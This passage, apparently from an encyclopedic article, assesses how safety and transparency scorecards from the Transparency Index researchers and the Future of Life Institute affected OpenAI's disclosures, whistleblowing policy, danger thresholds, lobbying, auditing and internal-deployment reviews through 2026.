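The clearest effect of a scorecard on OpenAI is modest. Wan and colleagues report that every company assessed in both 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI, released new information for the second edition of the Transparency Index. No law required this, so the companies were responding voluntarily to the researchers' requests. OpenAI was also one of only seven companies that agreed to submit a report for the 2025 edition, when the share of contacted companies that did so fell from 74 to 30 percent. But OpenAI did not maintain all its disclosures, and it stopped naming its compute provider.

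The transparency researchers also say their 2025 edition led some companies to reveal how they protect model files from theft, but they do not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

The Future of Life Institute's influence is harder to establish. In its *AI Safety Index* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a member of the first panel, said such evaluations could encourage competitors to adopt more responsible practices. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios in 2026 that its survey was already affecting "internal discussions" at companies, but did not name a policy that had changed. OpenAI has answered the survey in the last three editions, but answering it counts towards a company's grade. OpenAI received credit for its published whistleblowing policy in July 2025, although the institute attributes the publication to press reports about the company's exit agreements.

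The panel's recommendations are a better guide to how OpenAI responds to criticism, because OpenAI can act on them or ignore them before the next edition. In December 2025 the panel asked OpenAI to make its danger thresholds measurable and to reduce its lobbying against state safety laws. Seven months later, the panel had seen too little progress to drop either subject. It again asked for measurable thresholds, and it told OpenAI to bring its political positions into line with its stated commitments. Reviewers complained that the company had reversed its position on legislation in Illinois within a month.

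OpenAI later made two changes the panel had wanted. In December 2025 the panel asked for more independent auditing, and in November 2026 OpenAI began its program of embedded assessments. In July 2026 the panel asked OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using new models internally before staff used them widely, and OpenAI announced such a review that November. The Hugging Face break-in and the pressures that followed are more likely causes of both changes than the panel's advice.
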